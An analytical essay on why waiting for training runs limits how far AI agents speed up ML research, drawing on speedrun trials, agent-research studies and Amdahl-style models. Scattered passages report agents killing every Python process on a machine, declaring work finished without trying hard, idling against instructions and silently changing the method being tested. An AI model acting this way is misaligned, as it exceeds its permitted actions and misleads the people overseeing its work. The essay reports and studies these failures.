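Claude Code made a longer mistake of this kind, waiting for a training job that had crashed. The job's log stopped changing at 12:57. The agent checked it at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and noted that the timestamp was stuck. But memory use had gone up, so it decided that the output was probably buffered and kept waiting.

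Garikaparthi and colleagues also found that some agents launched compute-heavy runs before checking that their code worked, left no time for grading, or used the GPU poorly. Agents running several experiments at once often lost track of what they had tried and what had failed.

### Interpreting a silent log

The agent that cancelled its jobs and the agent that waited all day both saw a log with no new entries, but they drew opposite conclusions. The right conclusion depends on how often a healthy job would have written to the log.

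Suppose that one job in ten hangs, that a hung job writes nothing, and that a healthy one writes a line every *m* minutes on average, at random intervals. After *t* minutes of silence, the odds that the job has hung are

(1/9) · e^(t/m)

If a healthy job writes a line every ten minutes, 52 minutes of silence means a 95% chance that it has hung, so cancelling it is sensible. If it writes only every three hours, the chance is 13%, and the agent should wait. For the log that stopped at 12:57, even if a healthy job wrote only one line an hour, the odds of a failure would be above 200 to 1 by 20:46. Rising memory use would have to be very strong evidence that the job was still running to outweigh that.

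Before starting a job, an agent can make the script write a line to the log every hundred steps and save it immediately. If no new lines appear for several minutes, the agent then has reason to suspect that the job may have stalled.

### What better scaffolds can fix

Some of these failures are engineering problems that a scaffold can address. It can compare each log with its earlier state and report when nothing has changed for an hour, and it can reserve the last hour of the budget for grading. It can also stop an agent from killing processes it did not start. This would have helped the Claude Code agent that killed every Python process on the machine, including its own, while trying to clear up duplicate jobs.

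An alarm would have helped the agent with the frozen log less, because it had already noticed the problem and explained it away. The scaffold could automatically kill jobs that stop writing to their logs, but it would also kill healthy jobs that rarely write. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that simple prompt changes did not stop the habit, and they suggest training agents to monitor jobs better.

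The AgentTime study supports the view that much of this skill comes from the model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable 5.1 in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 tasks, and measured how strongly running time responded to the requested time, from 0 (no response) to 1 (a proportional response). Changing the model shifted this measure by about 0.7, compared with about 0.15 for changing the scaffold. However, the requested times went up to only 80 minutes, and following an instruction about time is a simpler skill than supervising a training run.

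A scaffold also can't determine which experiment is worth running for seven hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the GPT-5 agent the central idea of a paper's method, it built working versions on two tasks but scored below the baselines on both.

Their models date from 2025, and newer agents may handle jobs much better. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents that Zhou and colleagues studied in 2026 rarely left a GPU idle for lack of instructions. Those agents had both a newer model and a scaffold built for background jobs, so their success can't be credited to either one alone.

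### METR's real-time coordination factor

METR's time horizon tasks, and the messiness score METR uses to describe them, provide little evidence about this skill. The relevant property, "real-time coordination", applies to tasks where the agent must coordinate with other agents or services in real time, or must competently manage several real-time processes in parallel, so monitoring a single training run does not count.

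Under METR's scoring, a task in which the agent must watch a 12-hour run, notice that it has stalled, and restart it in time would get no point for real-time coordination. A rater might give it a point for having a "dynamic environment", which METR defines as one that changes in important ways even if the agent does nothing, but a task with no waiting could get the same point. METR could add a separate property for tasks in which success depends on supervising a long job, and the people who labelled the existing tasks could apply it without running any agents again.

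## How agents perform when every trial is a training run

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and contestants train it on web text with eight H100 GPUs until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.) Anyone who beats the record publishes their training script, and the next contestant can start from it. The record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes by May 2025. According to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026, and the time was down to 1.43 minutes.

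Each trial trains a real language model, and some results are useful outside the speedrun. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun. But feedback latency is short, and every record shortens it further. In eight hours, a contestant with one set of eight GPUs could run the original script ten times in a row, or the March 2026 script about 335 times.

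### How many runs it takes to see a gain

Two runs of the same script don't end with exactly the same loss, because each starts from a different random seed, a number that sets things such as the model's initial weights. A lucky seed can make a useless change look like an improvement.

The size of this noise can be worked out from a rule in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes trials from August 2026. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds, and the mean loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect set this margin so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. If losses follow a bell curve, the mean of eight runs has a standard error of

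0.00141 / 3.09 = 0.00046

and a single run has a standard deviation √8 times as large, or about 0.0013. By the earlier formula, n = 8s²/δ², telling apart two recipes whose losses differ by 0.0013 takes eight runs of each. If they differ by half as much, it takes 32.

Repeated runs lengthen the wait for a result. At the March 2026 record, one run takes about 1.4 minutes and eight in a row take about 11.4. In eight hours, an agent that works for two minutes per trial could test 140 ideas with one run each, or 36 with eight runs each. A person who works for 30 minutes per trial could test 15 ideas with one run each, or 12 with eight. The agent could therefore test about nine times as many ideas as the person with one run each, but only about three times as many with eight.

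An agent can save time by testing each idea once and repeating only the promising ones. If one idea in ten gets eight more runs, the agent can test about 105 ideas in eight hours. But it will miss many small gains. If it repeats an idea only when the first run beats the current recipe by at least two standard deviations, an idea with a real gain of one standard deviation will pass only 16% of the time.

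A single run per experiment is enough to detect an improvement when the gain is large relative to the noise. In *AutoScientists* (2026), nine agents shared one H100 to improve a similar small model, with five minutes of training per experiment. They ran 75 experiments in about 6.4 hours and kept seven improvements, which averaged about three times the standard deviation of the noise. If every experiment used its full five minutes, training took 6.25 of those hours, and eliminating the agents' thinking time would have saved less than ten minutes.

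### Repeating what people had already found

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the contest's early history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the script behind one record and tried to match the speed-up that a person had achieved in the next. It worked either without a hint or with a description of the person's changes. The description could be pseudocode, ordinary text, a short imitation of a research paper, or a combination of these. The score was the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

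FSR = (t₁ − t′) / (t₁ − t₂)

Here t₁ is the training time of the starting record, t₂ is that of the next record, and t′ is the time the agent achieved. If the human record fell from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent reached 196, the agent recovered 20% of that improvement.

Each agent could test 20 solutions, running each for up to 60 minutes. A full attempt took about ten hours on average, or half an hour per solution. Without hints, none of the agents recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. Hints helped, but the agents struggled even when the hints described the changes in detail.

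Zhao and colleagues tested older models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but their comparison of search methods is more relevant to waiting. In one method, the agent made 20 separate changes to the starting script and kept the best. In others, it built on the results of earlier trials. The first method generally did as well as the others or better, which suggests that these agents learned little from one training run that helped them design the next. They could therefore have run all 20 trials at once without lowering their scores.

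### Records that credit AI agents

By April 2026, the official history credited an AI agent in four of the 77 records. METR found that all four were real improvements but none was among the contest's more original ideas. Three of the agents, Hiverge, Locus and Aster, mainly made the training code run faster on the hardware. The fourth, Station, changed the training schedule and found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the script's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

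The gains were small. According to *Aster* (2026), a paper by the agent's developers, Aster cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations, a gain of about 1.6%. Hiverge gained 1.3% and Locus 0.9%.

These records are little evidence of how agents use their trials. A person shares the credit for each one, and METR points out that nobody has disclosed how much that person directed the agent, how much computing the agent used, or how many attempts failed first. The four records also looked much like a random sample of recent human ones, so they are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

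### Prime Intellect's trials

Prime Intellect has published the largest trials of agents on the speedrun. It sells computing power, so it benefits if people believe long agent runs on many GPUs are worthwhile, but it has released the agents' logs and code so others can check its claims.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The agents worked on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and scores entries by the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours, an average of 1.4 GPU-hours per run, or about ten minutes on a node of eight GPUs.

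Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, both better than the human record of 2,990. But the agents could read code that people had submitted, and they built heavily on it. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check progress, but sometimes to restart an agent or tell it to stop concentrating on one method. By August, the latest human claim was 2,600 steps.

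Both agents stopped things too soon, in different ways. Claude Code stopped working for about 22 hours in total during its first campaign, because it repeatedly decided that it had run out of ideas and asked for directions, although its instructions told it to continue. Once, it stayed idle for two and a half hours until somebody told it to keep going. The agent was waiting for a person during these hours, but in a record of wall-clock time they could be mistaken for compute wait.

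Codex kept working but sometimes killed a training run too early. Training scripts usually lower the learning rate, which scales each change to the model's weights, towards the end of a run, and the loss often drops noticeably as they do. Stopping before this process is complete makes a good recipe look worse than it is. Pakhomov and colleagues described an agent that made the opposite mistake and trained eight losing optimizers to the end. Neither always finishing runs nor always stopping them early would have been right in both cases.

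For the August trials, Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the same version of the contest, in 153 runs that lasted up to about eight days. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. It started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps under the eight-seed rule, 690 more than the human claim of 2,600. If a training run still took about ten minutes, checking a record took nearly an hour and a half, and an agent could make at most 17 checks a day.

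| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

The number of trials does not explain the differences between models. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect compared the models after equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of generated text. Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The stronger models got more out of each experiment. They tested borderline results on three seeds before deciding whether to run eight, and they returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models dropped whole groups of ideas after a bad result on one seed,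 or took a crash caused by their own bug as evidence that the idea was bad.

Some agents also found a way to reduce the noise. Prime Intellect had deliberately not told them that the loss varies slightly even when a recipe is repeated on the same seed. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered this and found that the variation was much smaller than the variation between seeds. Two recipes are therefore easier to compare when run on the same seed. If using the same seed cuts the noise to a third, and a change to the recipe helps equally on every seed, the agent needs only a ninth as many runs.

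Small differences in the ranking mean little, because two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, which favours lucky runs. No person worked under the same conditions as the agents. The 2,600 steps came from a whole community's work, and an agent that closes much of the gap may partly be recalling published methods from its training data.

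### Independent trials on the speedrun

METR (2026), which does not sell compute, ran six agents on the original, timed contest. Each agent had up to five days and $10,000, including GPU costs. They started from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds.

METR first gave agents one node of eight GPUs, then changed to four nodes and let jobs run in the background. It informally estimated that the agents then spent about twice as much money per hour on generating text, because they waited less between experiments. If an agent generates text at the same rate whenever it is active, it must have been waiting at least half the time in the original set-up.

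METR told the agents to try ideas with a few runs and confirm the good ones with eight. Afterwards, it re-ran each solution at least 40 times if the agent had claimed progress. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, as one would expect when an agent keeps the best of many noisy scores. The gains of the two newest models held up, at about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of their ideas were good enough to accept, but described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs".

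METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, so Opus 4.8 did the equivalent of roughly 24 hours of human work in up to five days. The human figure comes from interviews with two leading contestants and from a language model that estimated the effort behind each record. METR told the model to exclude training time, so its estimates cover only active labour, whereas the agent's five days include all its waiting.

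The cost comparison also treats waiting on experiments differently for agents and humans. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, but METR left compute out of the human cost because each of the two contestants had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. One contestant said that progress was limited by ideas rather than compute.

*NanoGPT-Bench*, a benchmark by Intology, the company behind Locus, reports a similar result. Agents given about 2.7 days on one node without internet access recovered 9.3% of the progress humans made in five months. They used most of their compute to tune settings and rarely tried new algorithms.

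These results support Prime Intellect's description of how agents work, and METR also found Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5. They don't confirm the 82% for Fable 5, because METR's trials included only older models.

Training an agent on the contest itself could also inflate such results. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) shows that this is practical by using reinforcement learning to train an agent on the speedrun. METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they do the same.

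### Six days on an open research question

In the speedrun, an automatic score ranks every trial. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that have no such score. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

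An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, plus GPU credits, and could check its remaining money, compute and time at any point. The deadline was 120 hours, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended by 24. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

The agents handled the engineering. They repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU-hours. People stepped in only to deal with logistics, such as fixing a bug in the agents' software, and to ask for clearer writing at the end. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the writing, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

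Both agents committed to an approach early. The one working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work.

Both agents also left much of their model-use budgets unspent. The first spent just over a third and the second about 41%. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, soon after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again. With the 24-hour extension, the personality-traits agent tried a new method in a nine-hour test on three GPUs. The method failed, and the agent recorded the result and stopped.

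Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which had the opposite budget problem. It spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses and began larger experiments only when little was left. The agent's paper had many of the same weaknesses.

### Whether waiting or judgement was the limit

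The timing of the decisions suggests that poor judgement limited these agents more than waiting did. When the second agent had rejected all six approaches, it still had more than 100 hours left, enough to run 11 nine-hour tests one after another even on a single set of GPUs. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults.

Waiting may still have influenced what the agents chose to do. A small test on artificial data finishes sooner than a large one on real data, and an agent that expects a long job to use up its time will prefer the small test. This is possible because, according to the earlier evidence, agents often overestimate their own running times. But these agents could see how much time they had left, and they didn't change their approach when plenty remained.

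The comparison with people also calls for caution. The original authors worked on their papers for much longer and used far more GPU time. When they reviewed the agents' papers, they knew an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had no option to report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards a paper with a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly. The study covered only two questions, so its results can't show how agents would do on research in general.

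Early stopping also occurs outside open-ended research and in newer models. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) gave agents eight hours to speed up the software that trains and runs large models. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 3 hours 36 minutes on average and Claude Opus 5.5 after 3 hours 25 minutes, each with a median speed-up of about 1.3x. GLM-5.3 worked for nearly five and a half hours and did slightly worse. An evaluator could test whether an agent that stops early has run out of useful ideas by making it continue and checking whether its score improves. METR's speedrun software makes agents continue because METR found that they often declare themselves finished without having tried very hard.

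An agent that keeps a long job running also has to preserve the method being tested. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 tasks built from the working sessions of real researchers. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, met every requirement on 66.2% of them, and running experiments was among the three hardest of seven research stages for every model. In one task, two attempts got a failed training job running again, with the model still learning. But one attempt had changed details of the method the researchers were following, and it failed four of 20 checks. If nobody had noticed, the researchers could have waited for the job to finish and got the result of a different experiment than the one they intended.

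### Trial lengths and results

The table lists the studies by approximate trial length, shortest first. The ten-minute figures for Prime Intellect and the average for Zhao and colleagues are calculated from the totals they report.

| Study | Length of one trial | Time allowed or used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 1.4 minutes, with eight runs to confirm | Up to 5 days | Training 1% to 1.5% faster with the two newest models |
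| *NanoGPT-Bench* | Minutes | About 2.7 days | 9.3% of human progress recovered |
| *AutoScientists* | 5 minutes | About 6.4 hours | 7 improvements from 75 trials |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | About 10 minutes | 2 weeks | 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990 |
| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | About 10 minutes, with eight runs to confirm | Up to about 8 days | Best model closed 82% of the gap to the human claim |
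| Zhao and colleagues | About 30 minutes, at most 60 | About 10 hours | Under 20% of the human speed-up without hints |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Up to nine hours or more | 6 days | Both papers rejected |

The results do not get steadily worse as trials get longer, but this isn't evidence against an effect of latency, because much else differs between the rows. The agents use models from different years. Some start from a record that people had refined for nearly two years, where a 1% gain is a good result, and others start from a baseline with known room for improvement. The measures of success range from a time in seconds to a reviewer's opinion.

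Looking at one model removes some of these differences. Opus 4.8 made the timed speedrun 1.5% faster, closed 39% of the gap in the version that counts steps, and wrote the papers that the reviewers rejected, but it ran in different software each time. The research papers also required longer trials than the speedrun and had no automatic score, so either difference could explain the worse result.

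The speedrun's two tracks offer a better comparison. The second track uses a 350-million-parameter model and a target loss of 2.92, so training takes longer, but it has the same kind of score. An evaluator could give the same agents the same GPUs and number of days on both tracks, and compare their progress with what people have achieved on each.

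## From task horizons to the speed of real experiment cycles

A laboratory that gives an experiment to an agent will want to know whether the agent can do it, how much of a researcher's labour it saves, and how much sooner the result arrives. A time horizon addresses only the first of these. The labour saved and the time saved can differ widely, even for the same agent on the same task.

A ten-hour experiment cycle might consist of three hours of active labour and a seven-hour training run. Suppose an agent does the active part in 18 minutes, and a researcher spends 15 minutes instructing it and 15 minutes checking the result. If the agent succeeds, the cycle takes 7 hours 48 minutes. The researcher's working time falls sixfold, from three hours to half an hour, but the cycle is only 1.28 times as fast.

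Failures widen the difference. Suppose the agent has a ten-hour horizon, so that it succeeds at this task half of the time, and that the researcher notices a failure only when she checks the finished result. She then does the whole task herself. On average,

- her labour comes to 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 hours
- the result takes 7.8 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.8 hours

The agent saves her an hour of work but delays her result by nearly three hours. It saves labour if it succeeds more than 17% of the time, but it gets her the result sooner only if it succeeds more than 78% of the time. By METR's formula with β = 1, a 78% success rate on this task requires a horizon of about 35 hours. The 78% threshold would fall to 31% if a quick test exposed every failing attempt within an hour.

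In his January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa also warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean all shorter tasks can be delegated. He thinks that where reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify, some tasks need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating. METR can't measure horizons at such rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far less than 1% of them broken or unfair.

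### What Kwa would measure

Kwa describes the data that would turn a horizon into a research speed-up. For a task of X hours and an AI with a horizon of Y hours, somebody has to measure how long a person working with that AI spends writing prompts, waiting for the model's output, checking it, and writing code by hand. In its simplest form, the calculation is then

speed-up = time without AI / (prompting + waiting for output + checking + manual work)

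Suppose the researcher uses AI for the three hours of active labour. She spends 20 minutes on prompts, ten minutes waiting for output, 30 minutes checking it and an hour writing code herself, so she finishes in two hours, a speed-up of 1.5. With the seven-hour run included, the total falls from ten hours to nine, a speed-up of 1.11. Kwa's list includes waits for the model but not for experiments, though he does not present it as complete. Logs that covered only the researcher's activity would give a speed-up of 1.5.

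Kwa expects the measurements to need screen recordings or logs from an AI code editor such as Cursor. Task horizons can't replace these measurements because human effort doesn't fall in proportion as horizons grow. An AI with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but he expects its remaining failures to be more complex and take more work to fix. If a researcher used to step in four times for 15 minutes each and now steps in twice for 30 minutes each, she still spends an hour.

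METR's tasks differ from a laboratory's work in two other ways. Kwa thinks that top engineers, including laboratory staff, would be faster than METR's baseliners, so an agent that completes an eight-hour task may save such an engineer fewer than eight hours. METR's tasks are also self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most months-long work requires collaboration. Kwa therefore considers it unsettled whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's usual feedback.

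### The limit set by waiting

Let *w* be the share of a cycle that is compute wait, and suppose that an agent does the rest *s* times as fast. The new cycle takes a fraction *w* + (1 − *w*)/*s* of the old one, so

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors. In the ten-hour cycle, an agent that does the three hours of labour ten times as fast shortens the cycle to 7 + 0.3 = 7.3 hours, a speed-up of 1.37. As *s* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 10/7, or 1.43. Replacing that agent with one a thousand times as fast would bring the result less than 20 minutes sooner.

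| Compute wait as a share of the cycle | Speed-up with labour ten times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | None |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 87% | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The last row uses the share of time that agents in the Athanor study spent waiting for jobs. Faster thinking would probably have helped them even less than the row suggests, because jobs already held the agents' GPUs for 93% of the available hours. The same jobs on the same machines could have finished at most about 1.08 times as fast.

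Human review, like compute, can stay slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic uses Amdahl's law to describe how human review of code has become a bottleneck in its own work as its model Claude writes more code. If one of the researcher's three hours of labour were a review that only she could do, the agent would cut her labour to 1.2 hours and the cycle to 8.2 hours.

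The law treats the run's length and the number of runs as fixed. Laboratories can change both.

### Ways around the wait

The most obvious response is to run experiments in parallel. While one experiment trains for seven hours, an agent that needs 18 minutes to prepare each experiment can prepare 23 more, whereas a person who needs three hours for each can prepare two. With enough GPUs, the agent's tenfold gain in labour speed could therefore produce ten times as many results, using ten times as much GPU time. But no result would arrive in under 7.3 hours, and five days would still allow only 16 rounds in which one result informs the next.

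The extra runs in each round also bring diminishing returns. Even with a perfect score, the average gain from picking the best recipe rises only from 1.4 standard deviations with eight runs to 1.8 with 16. Twice the compute buys about a quarter more improvement. (A laboratory can instead spread one run over more GPUs. With perfect scaling, twice the GPUs would finish it in 3.5 hours for the same GPU-hours, but communication between the chips usually takes up some of the gain.)

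Small proxy experiments save both time and compute. Suppose a smaller model trains in a tenth of the time, or 42 minutes. The person's cycle falls to 3 hours 42 minutes and the agent's to one hour, so the agent is 3.7 times as fast as the person, up from 1.37.

Findings from small models may not hold for larger ones, so a laboratory would want to test the winning recipe at full size. Ten proxy runs and one full-size run take the agent 17 hours and the person 44, compared with 73 and 100 hours for ten full-size runs. If only half of the proxy winners held up, the agent would need two rounds on average, but it would still finish in 34 hours and use 28 hours of training instead of 70. The method fails when the small model can't show the effect at all, for example because the idea only helps large models.

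Early stopping shortens only the unsuccessful runs. If the agent can reject eight out of ten recipes after an hour of training, its average cycle falls from 7.3 hours to 2.5. To do this, it has to judge from the early loss which runs to stop, and the Codex agent in Prime Intellect's trials sometimes got this wrong.

Choosing experiments better can save more time than faster labour, even though it doesn't shorten any cycle, because each unnecessary experiment avoided removes a whole wait. Suppose a person needs four ten-hour cycles, or 40 hours, to find an improvement. An agent with better judgement that needs only two cycles finishes in 14.6 hours, which is 2.7 times as fast and well beyond Amdahl's limit for a single cycle. An agent with worse judgement that needs six cycles takes 43.8 hours, which is longer than the person takes even though each of the agent's cycles is shorter.

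Faster training code shortens the run itself in every later experiment. Doubling the code's speed cuts the agent's cycle to 3.8 hours. The gain can be as large as in Anthropic's training-code test or as small as the 1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun, which would save about six minutes of a seven-hour run. Some gains are also strictly limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels that already run at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as fast.

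The table compares these changes for an agent that works around the clock and needs 18 minutes of labour per experiment. One set of GPUs trains one full-size model at a time.

| Change | Time to one result | Results in 100 hours | Sets of GPUs | Training time per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 h | 14 | 1 | 7 h |
| Four runs in parallel | 7.3 h | 55 | 4 | 7 h |
| Proxy runs a tenth as long | 1 h | 100 | 1 | 0.7 h |
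| Eight runs in ten stopped after an hour | 1.3 h or 7.3 h | 40 | 1 | 2.2 h on average |
| Better choice of experiments | 7.3 h | 14, but fewer needed | 1 | 7 h |
| Training code twice as fast | 3.8 h | 26 | 1 | 3.5 h |

Agents also gain an advantage by working around the clock. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional, Dean W. Ball expects that the vast majority of the staff at leading laboratories will soon be AI systems that do not sleep. If the researcher spends two hours preparing a run and starts it at 11 a.m., it ends at 6 p.m., after she has gone home. She spends an hour on the result the next morning and then prepares another run, so her ten-hour cycle takes a day. She completes five cycles a week, while an agent that never stops completes 23. The agent is therefore 4.6 times as fast by the calendar, although only 1.37 times as fast when both are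 working.

Working at night helps the agent only if GPUs would otherwise be idle, and it helps less as runs get longer. With 14-hour runs, the researcher still completes five cycles a week, because each run ends while she is asleep, but the agent completes only about 12. When a run takes a week, working at night gives the agent almost no advantage.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Proxies, early stopping and better choices all use thought to save computing. How far this can go is the main dispute about whether AI agents will greatly accelerate AI research, and economists express it as the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ. A common formula for research output is

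R = [0.3 · L^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.7 · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where *L* is the amount of labour and *E* the amount of computing for experiments, both starting at 1. The weights here come from the ten-hour cycle. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(0.3/L + 0.7/E), which is Amdahl's law. A laboratory that can't adapt its experiments at all as labour gets cheaper, and needs a fixed amount of each input for every result, has a σ of zero. One that can easily replace computing with thought has a σ above 1.

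| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 13.7 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies. In their baseline model, compute and labour were strong substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was about zero. The same data therefore support either the bottom of the table or the top, depending on whether progress requires experiments as large as the biggest models. Data on wages and research compute were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

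Experiment size matters because frontier models have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's compute grew 3.3-fold in a year and the compute needed for a frontier training run grew 4.5-fold, the laboratory could run 27% fewer frontier-scale experiments than the year before, no matter how many agents were designing them.

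People who expect horizons to carry over to research can accept Amdahl's law but deny that experiment runs will stay the same. *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, takes roughly this view. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the forecast assumes that very strong coding agents will become research agents with a better understanding of experiments. Such agents would get more from small models and run fewer useless jobs, and could write faster training code. Whitfill and Wu agree that acceleration would depend less on compute if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Horizons on METR's tasks would then matter because the skill that lets agents complete longer tasks would also shorten the wait for experiments.

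Some evidence supports this view. In Prime Intellect's trials, the strongest models got more out of each experiment, and newer models did better in Anthropic's test of research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues also report OpenAI's announcement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which they take as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The growth shows that OpenAI is willing to give agents chips that could have run experiments, but the company did not publish the starting share.

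Some evidence that the largest experiments are hard to replace comes from the history of training methods. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. Over three years, those rates would compound to factors of 3.4 and 15.6. A researcher who tested every idea only on a small model would have seen much less of the benefit and might have rejected some of the best ideas. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping until somebody trains a larger model.

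OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that its researchers had more experiments to run than its GPUs could handle. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in the week after new security rules restricted work on the company's model GPT-6 Astra, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Allocations to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If ideas or labour had been the main constraint, more of those GPUs would probably have sat idle. However, the replacement experiments may have been less valuable, and one week at one company is weak evidence. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

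Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expected the pace of improvement to depend almost entirely on available compute if models could fully improve themselves.

Compute is also a different constraint from serial run time. A laboratory with ten times the GPUs can run ten independent week-long experiments at once, but ten that each depend on the previous one still take 70 days. Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental compute as an amount, with no term for how long an experiment takes, so their model can't distinguish these cases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves bottlenecks in training and experimental compute to future research.

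### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Progress becomes self-sustaining in their model if

r · u · c > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, *u* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and *c* is the number of points that come from better algorithms. They set *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set *c* at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about seven points. The threshold for *u* is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

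To compare this with recent progress, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain per point should be even lower. But they also think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

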